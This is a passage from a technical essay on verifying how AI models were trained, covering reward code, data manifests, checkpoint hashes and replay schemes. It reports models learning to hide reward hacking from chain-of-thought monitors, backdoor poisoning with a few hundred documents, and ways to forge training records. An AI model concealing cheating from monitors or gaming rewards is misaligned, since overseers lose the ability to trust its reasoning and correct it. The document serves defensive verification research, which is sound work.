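Suppose a model cheats in the same way on two attempts at a programming task, by copying the expected outputs into the program. Its reasoning in the first attempt includes the sentence "I'll hard-code the answers", while its reasoning in the second doesn't mention the trick. Both attempts pass the tests and earn 1 point. A monitor then subtracts 0.5 from any attempt in which it finds talk of cheating. The attempts now score 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75, so training makes the first less likely and the second more likely, although the cheating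 was identical.

Google measured the effect of training on the reasoning in a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

During training, words related to "reward hacking", the technical name for such cheating, became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

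If hacks grew in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. This is only a rough illustration, because hack-like features don't measure the number of hacks directly. In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop, though comparing two runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

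### Testing the claim about reasoning

Taken literally, "we did not train on the reasoning" is false for most models that learn by reinforcement. A reward for the final answer normally changes the probability of every token in the attempt, including the reasoning. The useful version of the claim is that the reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. For a task x, reasoning z and answer y, this means

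R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y)

for any other reasoning z′. The monitor in the example above breaks this rule, because it gives different rewards to the same answer.

To test it, an outsider needs the code that selects which part of an attempt goes to the grader. A fault there can be as small as one setting:

```
reward.shortcut_penalty.weight   0.5
reward.shortcut_penalty.input    full_transcript
```

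If the second value were "answer_only", and the code removed the reasoning correctly, the penalty would satisfy the rule. The verifier also needs the grader itself. For a search tool, this is its word list, and for a language model acting as a judge, it is the hash of its weights, its instructions and its sampling settings. Trainers may want to keep these instructions secret, but they can still commit to them during the run.

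A judge that the trainer rents from another company is harder to record, because the trainer can't hash weights it doesn't have. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months, with no public list of changes. If a judge changed that much during a run, the trainer's settings would still show the same name. Saving the judge's inputs and scores would at least preserve what it did.

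Each of these records must include the range of steps and the tasks it applies to, because large runs use many training environments (collections of tasks with their own graders), and different teams may write them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this can go wrong. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, to the reward code in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller error of the same kind.

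Redwood Research suggests two checks that the trainer could have made and that an outsider could also make with the right records. One is to inspect 100 random examples of the exact text that the reward code received. If 8 per cent of episodes contain the fault, the chance that none of the 100 examples contains it is 0.92^100, or about 0.02 per cent. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes, so 100 examples would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected episode. The verifier would need at least 30,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance.

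The faulty episodes in that smaller error were concentrated near the end of training, so it makes sense to sample more episodes from there. If they had all fallen within the last 1 per cent of episodes and made up as much as 1 per cent of that part, a sample of about 300 from it could have been enough to find one. The trainer must commit to the full set of inputs before the verifier chooses the sample, because otherwise the trainer could remove the faulty ones.

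The other check applies the equation above. The verifier takes a recorded attempt, changes only the reasoning, and runs the recorded grader again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's normal random variation, the grader depends on the reasoning. The replacement text should include an open admission of cheating, because a grader that searches for particular words might not react to a harmless change. The checks are simple. Redwood Research, judging Anthropic's internal systems from outside, guesses that Anthropic could have found the error in a few hours and that a reliable process for preventing it would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

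Passing both checks would support the claim about rewards, but it would not show that the reasoning faithfully describes what the model is doing. Ryan, one of the article's contributors, thinks Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that the accidental exposure is not the main cause. In his view, the models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so pressure on the answers affects both. Examples written by an earlier model could also pass on its habits, and a verifier would have to look for those in the training data.

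The equation can hold even when a monitor of the reasoning affects the weights. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT and tests it on small models with simple monitors. When a monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which the trainer deletes after training. The reward stays the same, but the monitor's flags determine which weights change. If that monitor reads the reasoning, the reward code alone would mislead a verifier about whether the monitoring affects the weights. The log would also need to record the monitor, the rule that directs the updates, and the deletion.

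### Harmful or unrecorded code

A hash identifies code but doesn't show whether it is safe. In early 2026, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers compromised a dependency in the release process of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. The attackers then published a version with a back door that stole passwords and other credentials. A container with that version has a valid digest, and a verifier who rebuilds it from the same packages gets the same back door. Once someone discovers the attack, the trainer can search its logs for every run that used the bad version.

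An accurate log of Anthropic's faulty runs would have contained the code that exposed the reasoning, with matching hashes. Someone would still have had to read that code or test the grader to find the error. The wider software supply contains hundreds of millions of lines, so no verifier will read all of it. Reward code and the few files that load or save weights are probably the best places to start.

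It is even harder to show that the recorded code was the only code that changed the weights. Another program with access to the same machine could change them in memory between two steps, or replace a checkpoint file while the run was stopped. Neither change would alter the hashes of the container or the update program. Loading a checkpoint can also run extra code, because some file formats can store instructions alongside the numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

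The trainer also controls the program that writes the log, so it could run altered code while logging the hash of the original. Hashes of the settings and code therefore show only what the trainer declared. To check whether that code produced the next set of weights, the verifier has to compare the declared calculation with the training state before and after it.

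## What do data-shard manifests with Merkle roots prove?

A data-shard manifest lists the files, or shards, that hold the training data, with a hash for each. If the trainer publishes the Merkle root of these hashes, it can later prove that any given shard is in the list.

A Merkle inclusion proof shows that an item was in the dataset the trainer prepared. Further records are needed to establish whether the model trained on that item and whether it also trained on anything outside the dataset.

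### Building a manifest

The trainer first chooses what each leaf of the tree stands for, which can be a file, a document or a sequence of tokens. Take a dataset of 15.6 trillion tokens that the training program cuts into sequences of 8,192. With one leaf per sequence, the number of leaves is

15,600,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 1.9 billion

This tree needs 31 levels, because 30 levels can hold only 1.07 billion leaves, while 31 can hold 2.15 billion. At 32 bytes per level, an inclusion proof takes 992 bytes, or about 1 kilobyte. The table compares the three choices, assuming files of 1 billion tokens, documents averaging 1,000 tokens, and 4 bytes per token.

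| Leaf | Number of leaves | Inclusion proof | What a verifier needs to check one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 15,600 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | The whole file, about 4 gigabytes |
| Document | 15.6 billion | 34 hashes, 1,088 bytes | The document |
| Token sequence | 1.9 billion | 31 hashes, 992 bytes | The tokenizer and every sequence that holds part of the document |

Sequences are closest to the model's input, but they rarely match documents. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, a guide to an open-source training library, explains that fixed-length training can split a document across several sequences. A trainer can avoid choosing between files and documents by building a small tree over the documents in each file and using the roots as the leaves of the main tree. The verifier also needs an index to connect documents with sequences. Trainers often already have one. For example,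 NVIDIA's *datasets package* describes an index file that accompanies each data file and gives the length and starting byte of every sequence.

A leaf can cover more than the training text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which uses audio data, hashes each sample's identifier and label together with the hashes of its sound file and of the features computed from it, so changing a single label changes the root. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the manifest also covers the data's source, licence and preprocessing. The root therefore fixes what the trainer recorded about a licence, even if that record is wrong.

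The leaves also need a fixed order, because the same hashes in a different order give a different root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for public logs of website certificates. It puts one marker byte before each data item and a different one before each pair of hashes. Without the markers, someone could present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a data item. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking outsourced training, hashes each item together with its position, so a proof also shows the item's place in the list.

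The trainer should publish the root before the first training step. The training program should then check the data against the root. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the program stops before loading anything if the two don't match. If Marin had built a manifest from its corrected data, this check would have stopped the Bison cooldown.

Trainers also add data during a run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added more recent web pages in the later stages of pre-training. Each addition needs a new root, which the trainer should publish before using the new data. The proof that the old entries are unchanged takes at most 32 hashes for a tree with 1.9 billion leaves, by a formula from Laurie and colleagues.

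### From the manifest to the batches

An item can be in the manifest without reaching the model. MaxText, another open-source training library, can treat a collection of files as one long list of sequences and drop the tokens left over at the end of each file. A file of 20,000 tokens yields two sequences of 8,192, and the last 3,616 tokens are dropped. A document that falls entirely within those tokens has a valid inclusion proof, but the model never trains on it.

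To work out which sequences the model trained on at each step, a verifier needs to know the order in which they were used, which depends on the random seed, the version of the sampler (the code that picks the next sequences), and the share of each data source in the mix. The verifier also needs a list of any batches the trainer skipped or repeated.

As a small example, suppose a dataset has ten sequences, numbered 0 to 9, and the program reads two per step. At position x it reads sequence (3x + 2) mod 10. The batches are then:

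- Step 1: sequences 2 and 5
- Step 2: sequences 8 and 1
- Step 3: sequences 4 and 7
- Step 4: sequences 0 and 3
- Step 5: sequences 6 and 9

If an operator skips the second batch by hand, the model never trains on sequences 8 and 1, and every later batch arrives one step early, although the manifest and the seed haven't changed.

The mix determines how often the model sees each item. Suppose mathematical text makes up 10 per cent of a run of 15.6 trillion tokens, but the trainer has only 0.4 trillion tokens of it. The model will see that text almost four times, while the manifest lists it once. Meta raised the shares of mathematical and non-English text while training Llama 3, so a verifier would need to know the step at which each change took effect.

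Training libraries already protect the order to some extent, because engineers need it when they restart a run. MaxText calculates a fingerprint from the sequence length, the number format, the tokenizer and the list of files. According to its documentation, a change to any of these would "silently produce different batches" after a restart. But the list includes only each file's path, label and size, not a hash of its contents, so someone could apparently replace a file with another of the same size and keep the same fingerprint. OLMo-core's *data.data_loader* lists an option, "ignore_fingerprint_mismatch", which is off by default. The log should record it if an operator switches this option on.

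Checking the order of the training data can take little compute. The BigScience project kept the shuffled list of sequences from the start of its training run for a 13-billion-parameter English model. According to the project's notes on Hugging Face, rerunning the data loader without the training steps gives the same order. A verifier could list every planned batch this way without using the expensive chips needed for training.

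In Su and colleagues' scheme, the model's owner publishes the dataset's Merkle root, the seeds, the data order and the learning-rate schedule before the outside provider starts work, so anyone with the data can calculate the batch for every step. Marin changed its data and batch size during the 32B run, so it could have published such a plan only for one stretch of the run at a time.

### A seed that depends on the data

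If the trainer can choose the seed and the data freely, it may be able to invent a false history for a finished model. It could arrange or slightly alter innocent data so that each update moves the weights towards the ones it already has. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed to prevent this by calculating the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

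Here d₁ to dₙ are the data items, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of any item changes the seed s, which determines the random starting weights and the data order. The trainer therefore can't tailor an item to the weights that will be trained on it, because changing the item changes those weights. A verifier needs only r and the hashes of the items to recompute the seed. If the trainer adds a dataset later, it calculates a new seed for that part.

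This protects the plan, but the trainer might still not have followed it. Choi and colleagues also devised a statistical test, which relies on the tendency of models to fit recent training data better than comparable text they haven't seen. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on validation text − loss on d

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.00 at one checkpoint to 2.98 at the next, while the loss on one item falls from 3.01 to 2.90. The item's memorisation then rises from −0.01 to 0.08. If most of the items that the trainer lists for the interval between those checkpoints show a similar jump, the model probably trained on them during that interval.

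The main experiment trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after training on it. The test detected false checkpoints made by blending two real ones, and it usually detected when the trainer had secretly left out part of the declared data. A verifier who samples 1 per cent of the data can run the test, including the check of the seed, with about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for training. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

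The test can't find data that the trainer added in secret, because the verifier doesn't know which items to try. Choi and colleagues showed this themselves by adding 50 per cent more web text to one stretch of a run, or 5 per cent more text from GitHub. The test detected neither addition. Retraining that stretch revealed the additions, and an unusually large change in the weights showed which stretch to check. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches could go undetected. Liu and Sharma later measured how often the test detects added sequences and also found it unreliable.

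### Why small additions matter

An addition too small for these checks to detect can still change what a model does. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

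For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that normally follows, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. Still, a verifier who wants to rule out this kind of attack can't ignore even a few hundred missing entries.

File-level records are too coarse for that purpose. All 250 documents would take up 0.04 per cent of a single file of 1 billion tokens. If the trainer later hands over a copy with those documents removed, the hash won't match, but the mismatch doesn't show which tokens changed. Document-level hashes would show how many documents were missing or different. If each leaf also covers the document's source, a trainer who learns that a website was compromised can look up every document that came from it.

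Even the most detailed manifest doesn't show whether a document is harmful. If the documents in the largest run averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in a million was poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have had a 1 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one.

### Proving that an item was absent

To show that a model did not train on an item, the trainer has to account for everything it did train on. Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma built, records two kinds of hash for every batch. A secure hash fixes the batch as a whole. A rolling hash then gives a number for every run of L consecutive tokens, so that a verifier can search for a passage wherever it starts. If the tokens in a run are t₁ to t_L, the number is

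h = (t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod p

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. The calculation is fast because the program can get each value from the one before by removing the oldest token and adding the next.

With a = 10, p = 97 and L = 3, a batch with the tokens 4, 7, 2, 9 contains two runs of three tokens. The first gives 472 mod 97 = 84, and the second gives 729 mod 97 = 50. To check whether the model trained on 7, 2, 9, a verifier calculates 50 and finds it in the record. But 6, 3, 2 also gives 50, so a match can be false. A large prime makes false matches rare, and the trainer can show whether a match is real by revealing the batch, which the verifier checks against the secure hash. The same tokens always give the same number, so if the verifier finds no match, that run was in none of the recorded batches.

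This proves absence only if the record covers every batch that changed the weights. Witnesses addresses this by linking each batch to fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and by repeating a random sample of training steps. If 250 undeclared documents each fell in a different step, and the system repeated 1 per cent of steps, the chance of repeating at least one of those steps would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 per cent. If the documents all fell in 20 steps, the chance would be about 18 per cent. But concentrating them might make the attack harder. Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up a large share of each batch, the attack needed more of them to work, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the trigger.

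A verifier who has only a Merkle root can't search the list for an item, so the trainer has to prove that the item is absent. One way is to sort the leaves by hash. Suppose the items have the hashes 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14. The trainer proves that 7 and 9 are both in the tree and next to each other, so 8 can't be in it. With 1.9 billion leaves, the two proofs take up to 60 hashes, or about 2 kilobytes.

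The blog post *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) explains how a dishonest trainer can fake a proof that a value is absent from a sorted Merkle tree. The trainer keeps 7 and 9 side by side but puts 8 out of order at the far end. The trainer can then show one person the adjacent 7 and 9 as proof that 8 is absent, and prove to another that 8 is present. Storing the lowest and highest values below each branching point and including them in the hashes would expose the misplaced 8.

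The post recommends a different kind of tree, in which an item's hash determines its position. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) describes a sparse Merkle tree, which has a position for every possible hash and leaves nearly all of them empty. To prove that an item is absent, the trainer shows that its position is empty. Neither the trainer nor an accuser can move the item elsewhere, because the verifier can work out its position from its hash.

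An auditor who receives all the leaf hashes doesn't need a special tree to check that an item is absent. For 1.9 billion sequences, the list takes about 61 gigabytes, and the auditor can check it against the ordinary root and then sort it. With either method, the list must contain the items the model consumed. Proof that dataset X is missing from the prepared data doesn't show that the model never trained on it if the training program also read a file from another folder.

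### Reworded and re-tokenised text

Hashes match only exact copies, so one extra space in a document prevents a match. The rolling hash tolerates a different starting point, but every token within the run still has to match. With L = 32, changing every twentieth token would leave no matching run, since any 32 consecutive tokens would include at least one change. A smaller L would catch more edited copies but also match common phrases and standard licence notices. A paraphrase can keep all the information in a passage without sharing any long run of tokens with it.

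If the trainer switches to another tokenizer, the same text may also turn into different token numbers, and a verifier who searches with the old numbers will find nothing. Sequence-level leaves can change even with one tokenizer. Llama 3's largest model began with sequences of 4,096 tokens and moved to 8,192 after 252 million tokens, so the same document would have produced different leaves before and after the change. A trainer can reduce these problems by also hashing the original text and recording which tokenizer was used.

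When a verifier uses hashes to test the claim "not trained on dataset X", the test can show only that no recorded batch contained an exact passage of a certain length from X. To look for paraphrases, someone has to examine the text itself. The manifest then only lets that person confirm that the text they received is the text the trainer committed to.

### Data that the model produces during training

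In reinforcement learning, much of the training data doesn't exist when the run begins, because the model generates it by attempting tasks. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their method because the trainer can't calculate a seed from unknown data.

The trainer can still commit in advance to the prompts, the graders and the environments. It can commit to each group of attempts as soon as the model has produced them, before using them in an update. An entry for one attempt in an invented run might look like this:

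```
prompt           a417...  (prompt manifest, item 88,214)
attempt          3 of 64
generated by     6d08...  (weights after step 1,200)
sampling         temperature 1.0, seed 5521
environment      c95e...
text             e3b7...  (with results from tools)
grader           20fb...
reward           1
used at          step 1,204
```

The entry needs both step numbers because large systems often keep generating attempts while the weights change. Many training methods correct for the delay by comparing the attempt's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced it. If these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, the method multiplies the attempt's effect by 1.5. A verifier who assumed that the current weights had produced the attempt would multiply by 1 and calculate a different update.

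A verifier with access to the recorded weights can also test where an attempt came from by giving the model the recorded text and calculating how likely each token was. This is more practical than generating the attempt again, which may produce different text even if the trainer was honest, because a small rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. Text from another company's model would probably contain some tokens that are very unlikely under the recorded weights. The test could support a claim like Microsoft's that it did not distil third-party models, although two similar models might be hard to tell apart.

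The log also has to include the attempts the trainer discarded. Suppose a model attempts a question about phones 64 times, and the trainer keeps only the four answers that recommend its own brand. All four came from the model, so they would pass the test, but the trainer's selection changes what the model learns. A verifier can discover this only from the full set of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

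Attempts can also bring in outside text. A model that searches the web during training may open a page that isn't in any manifest but contains the answers to a benchmark. The page may change later, so the trainer needs to save what the tool returned. Anyone checking whether the model saw the benchmark should search these saved results too.

An earlier model can pass on facts from a dataset X, as well as its own habits, through the training examples it generates. Comparing hashes of X and the new training data would not detect this, because the new data may not contain a single sentence from X. If each generated example includes the hash of the model that produced it, a verifier can find that model's log and check whether X appears there.

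## What do checkpoint hashes show, and when must the weights themselves be kept?

A log can record the training states before and after a stretch of training by storing a 32-byte hash of each checkpoint, however large the checkpoint is. The hash is enough for some checks, but others require the weights.

### From one hash to a chain

A published checkpoint hash shows that a file existed in exactly this form by the time the hash was published, but not where the numbers in the file came from. A trainer could publish an equally valid hash of random numbers or of a model downloaded from a competitor.

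A chain of checkpoint hashes also records which earlier states a model was trained from. Each checkpoint entry contains the hash of the state that training started from, the hash of the state it reached, and references to the settings, code and data used in between. A verifier hashes the released model, finds that hash in the log, and follows the earlier hashes back to step 0. For Marin 32B, the path would lead from the released Mantis model to the checkpoint at step 160,000 and then to the QK-Norm conversion at step 80,000, without passing through Bison.

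The chain contains only what the trainer declared, so a trainer could enter a competitor's weights as the result of steps 4,001 to 5,000. But the trainer would then be claiming that 1,000 steps with specific data and settings turn one known file into another, and anyone who has both files can test that claim.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) is a method for checking training in scientific projects. Its verifier tests separate stretches of a run, but the protocol doesn't require the chain: a stretch doesn't have to begin where the previous one ended, and the last doesn't have to end at the submitted model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could commit to stretches of an honest run and submit the model from another run. Comparing the hashes at the joins would prevent this and requires no training.

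A signature on the released file can't replace the chain, because it shows who released the model, not how it was trained. If a company signs a renamed copy of someone else's model, the signature is still valid. If Upstage had signed Solar Open, its critics would have had the same questions.

### Why the hash must cover the optimizer state

A trainer that commits only to the weights can choose the optimizer state afterwards, and may be able to use it to explain a false result. In the earlier one-weight example, the weight was 1.0, the optimizer state 0.2 and the gradient 0.5, and an honest step gave a new weight of 0.932. Suppose the trainer secretly replaced the new weight with 0.5. It could tell the verifier that the optimizer state before the step had been 5. The calculation would then give

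- s′ = 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5
- w′ = 1.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

and the false weight would pass. A value as large as 5 might arouse suspicion, but a real optimizer often keeps one or two such numbers for every weight, which gives the trainer billions of numbers to adjust.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, notes that saved checkpoints should include the optimizer state if the trainer uses an optimizer like Adam. Adam keeps two averages for each weight, so a full checkpoint can be about three times the size of the weights alone. It makes sense to log separate hashes of the full state and the weights, because people outside the company will usually receive only the weights.

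### Files that change form

The hash of a released model rarely matches the hash of the last training state, even if the trainer is honest, because trainers routinely change the form of their files before release.

The simplest case is re-sharding. A large checkpoint is split into many files, each containing the part of the state that one group of chips held. When Marin went from four groups of chips to three, the same weights would have had to be divided differently, so the file hashes would no longer have matched. A trainer can avoid this by hashing each weight matrix separately, in a fixed order and number format, and building a Merkle tree over the hashes. The root then stays the same however the trainer divides the weights among files. The tree also lets a verifier check one matrix without receiving the rest.

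Other conversions change the numbers. Trainers often keep 32-bit weights during training and publish 16-bit ones. Quantising goes further and rounds the weights to a small set of values so that the model needs less memory. If the values are multiples of 0.1, for example, 0.932 and 0.869 both become 0.9. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones, so a verifier has to start with the original file and repeat the conversion. An entry in an invented run might look like this:

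```
entry            3107
type             conversion
input            a90c...  (weights after step 250,000, 32-bit)
program          44de...
settings         16-bit output, round to nearest
output           7b15...  (published file)
```

The verifier runs the program on the input and compares the hash of the result with 7b15. Some quantisation methods also use sample texts to decide how to round, so their entries need a hash of those texts. The entry for a merge needs the hash of every parent model and its share in the merge.

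If the log has no entry for a conversion, hashes can't link the published weights to the last logged state. If the two are closely similar, a statistical comparison could support the claim that one came from the other. But the verifier would have to judge how much difference the conversion could explain, and the trainer could have made a small edit at the same time. The trainer also has to keep the input file. If it deletes the 32-bit weights after publishing the 16-bit version, nobody can repeat the conversion.

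### Replaying a stretch of training

To test an ordinary training entry, the verifier obtains the first checkpoint, confirms that it matches the logged hash, and runs the recorded code on the recorded batches. This requires the checkpoint's weights, which nobody can recover from the hash.

If the calculation repeats exactly, the verifier can hash the result and compare it with the log, without needing the second checkpoint. But small rounding differences are common when the calculation runs on different chips, and they change the hash. The verifier then needs the second checkpoint to measure how far its weights are from the recomputed ones.

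*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that later replay schemes build on. One of its two uses was to help the owner of a stolen model show that they had trained it. During training, the owner saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the items in each batch and hashes of those items. The owner then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Jia and colleagues considered saving only hashes of the weights, but rejected this because of the rounding differences.

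The verifier first checks that the run began with random weights, using a statistical test that compares each layer's weights with the distribution the owner declared. A trained model has little chance of passing. In the experiments, a small image classifier called ResNet-20 failed after an average of seven training steps, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. An owner who started from an existing model must supply a similar record for that model. Shavit suggests a stricter rule, that the trainer must generate the first weights from a short seed with a known program. The verifier can then regenerate them, so nobody has to store them.

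Next, the verifier replays selected stretches and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the saved weights. The stretches have to be short. When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and batches, the result differed from the original by about 95 per cent of the distance between two unrelated models. Restarting from the saved weights at every step reduced the largest difference to about 0.1 per cent of that distance.

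Longer stretches between comparisons need a looser tolerance, which also gives a dishonest trainer more room to manipulate the weights. Su and colleagues tested this on the language model Qwen3-4B, using a distance check modelled on Proof-of-Learning. A provider added a push towards a chosen wrong answer to its updates, as strong as the verifier's tolerance allowed. None of the attacks succeeded when the verifier compared the weights after every step, but all of them did when it compared them every 2,000 steps. The attacks were easier than they would have been on typical answers, because the targets were answers about which the model had been least certain.

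Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model, but left part of this as a conjecture. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers forged records that passed the test with less work. The original test is therefore no longer reliable against a determined forger, although later schemes still use its procedure of saving states, committing to them, and replaying a sample.

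### How many steps to replay

Replaying the whole run would cost about as much as training. Suppose instead that the verifier replays each step with probability p, and that a replay always exposes a false step. If k steps are false, the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − p)^k

| False steps | Chance of escape, 1% replayed | Chance of escape, 5% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
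| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 459 | 1% | Less than 0.0001% |

For a given replay rate and number of false steps, the chance of detection does not depend on the length of the run. If the verifier replays 1 per cent of steps, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 459 false steps, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. The trainer must commit to its states before it learns which steps the verifier will replay, because otherwise it could compute those steps honestly and falsify the rest.

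These figures apply when the verifier can start a replay at any step. If the trainer saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, the verifier has to choose whole intervals to replay. If the verifier checks 1 per cent of the intervals, a trainer who puts 100 false steps into one interval has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, compared with about 37 per cent if those steps are in 100 different intervals.

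Random checks are weakest against the fraud that matters most for a "from scratch" claim, because swapping in another company's weights takes only one false step. Jia and colleagues tested a version of this by training a new model from random weights for a while, then continuing the record with weights from a finished model, as if one had led to the other. The full run had 78,000 steps, so a verifier who replayed 200 at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the false step.

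Jia and colleagues solved this by replaying the largest changes first. The jump between the two models was far larger than any update from honest training, so checking the single largest change in each pass through the data was enough to find it. A forger could try to hide the jump by making several valid updates with an enormous learning rate, which would then be the largest changes. Jia and colleagues suggest also checking some updates at random and periodically testing the model's performance, which such large updates would probably damage.

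The two kinds of check work well together, because a trainer who divides one large jump into hundreds of small ones to avoid attention creates hundreds of false steps for a random check to find. The verifier should also repeat every conversion, merge and manual edit in the log, since there are usually few of them and a random sample would probably miss them all. To find the largest changes, the verifier needs the weights from every checkpoint, because the distance between two hashes doesn't show how much the weights changed.

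### Checking the run while it happens

Training Witnesses, a system Liu and Sharma presented in September 2026, replays steps during training, so the trainer doesn't have to keep an archive of checkpoints. A program called the prover runs on the trainer's machine and writes a signed record, which a verifier can check later with little computation.

The threat model assumes the trainer controls the training code, data, memory and storage but can't break standard hashes or signatures. The verifier has the starting weights and optimizer state, and Liu and Sharma leave it to the verifier to inspect them for anything hidden.

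For each step, the prover makes these records:

1. Before the update, it records a short fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, along with a hash of the optimizer state and the batch hashes.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
3. It calculates a number between 0 and 1 from these records and the previous entry. If the number is 0.01 or less, it replays the step.
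4. In a replay, it runs the recorded update program again and compares the sketch and the full optimizer state. It also compares one randomly chosen weight and records both values.
5. If the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, the prover records a hash of all its weights and a few randomly chosen values.

The prover signs each entry with a new key and includes the hash of the previous entry. The sketch and optimizer hash at the start of a step must match those at the end of the previous step. The trainer must commit to the result of a step before it can know whether the prover will replay that step.

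The sketch multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns, then hashes the result. For example, take a row of three weights, (3, 1, 2), and the fixed multipliers 1, 2 and −1. Multiplying them gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 3. Changing any one weight changes this number, so a trainer who wants to keep it at 3 has to change at least two, such as by changing the row to (5, 0, 2). With l columns of multipliers, a change the sketch can't detect must affect at least l + 1 weights in the row, which makes comparing a random weight more likely to expose it.

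The proof still gives only a weak guarantee against such changes. Suppose a trainer alters 1,000 of 100 million weights without changing the sketch. Even if the prover replays that step, the randomly chosen weight has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an altered one. If 1 per cent of steps are replayed, the chance of discovery is 1 in 10 million per false step, far below the 1 per cent in the table. Secretly adding training data is harder to hide, because it also changes the state of an optimizer like Adam, and the prover compares that state in full.

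Liu and Sharma looked for changes the sketch would miss by training a model with 100 million weights to alter its answers to chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same. The sketch detected every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but a better search method might find a change that the sketch misses. In other tests, with 1 per cent of steps replayed, they replaced, added or left out training sequences. The system detected the changes almost every time once the amount of altered data reached the level that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, and the detection rates closely matched the theory.

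The performance tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with 2.02 billion, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These figures come from two graphics processors that spent much of their time exchanging data, which gave the prover time to copy the optimizer state. Nobody has shown that the overhead would be similar on thousands of chips.

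The prover keeps the old state only briefly. It copies the optimizer state to main memory and, if it has to replay the step, recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. It then discards the copy. A later verifier can confirm that the log entries are consistent and that the released model matches one of them, but it can't rerun the replays, so it has to trust the prover.

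That trust depends on a protected program inside the prover, which holds the signing keys and checks the other components. Liu and Sharma disguised its code to make it hard to understand or alter, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or modify it. A trainer who managed this could sign a false record. They gave the AI model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false record that would pass, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence, because a company with a valuable model to disguise could spend months trying, and Liu and Sharma do not claim that the protection is fully secure. Their proof assumes a stronger arrangement, in which the prover supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program.

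A trainer might also restart a run repeatedly until the random checks missed every false step. With 459 false steps, this would take about 100 attempts on average. Witnesses registers each attempt and treats an abandoned one as a failure. Applied strictly, that rule could penalise honest trainers, since runs like Marin 32B go back to earlier checkpoints several times. The system would need to distinguish a rollback from a restart made to get a luckier sample.

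### Replaying from fewer saved states

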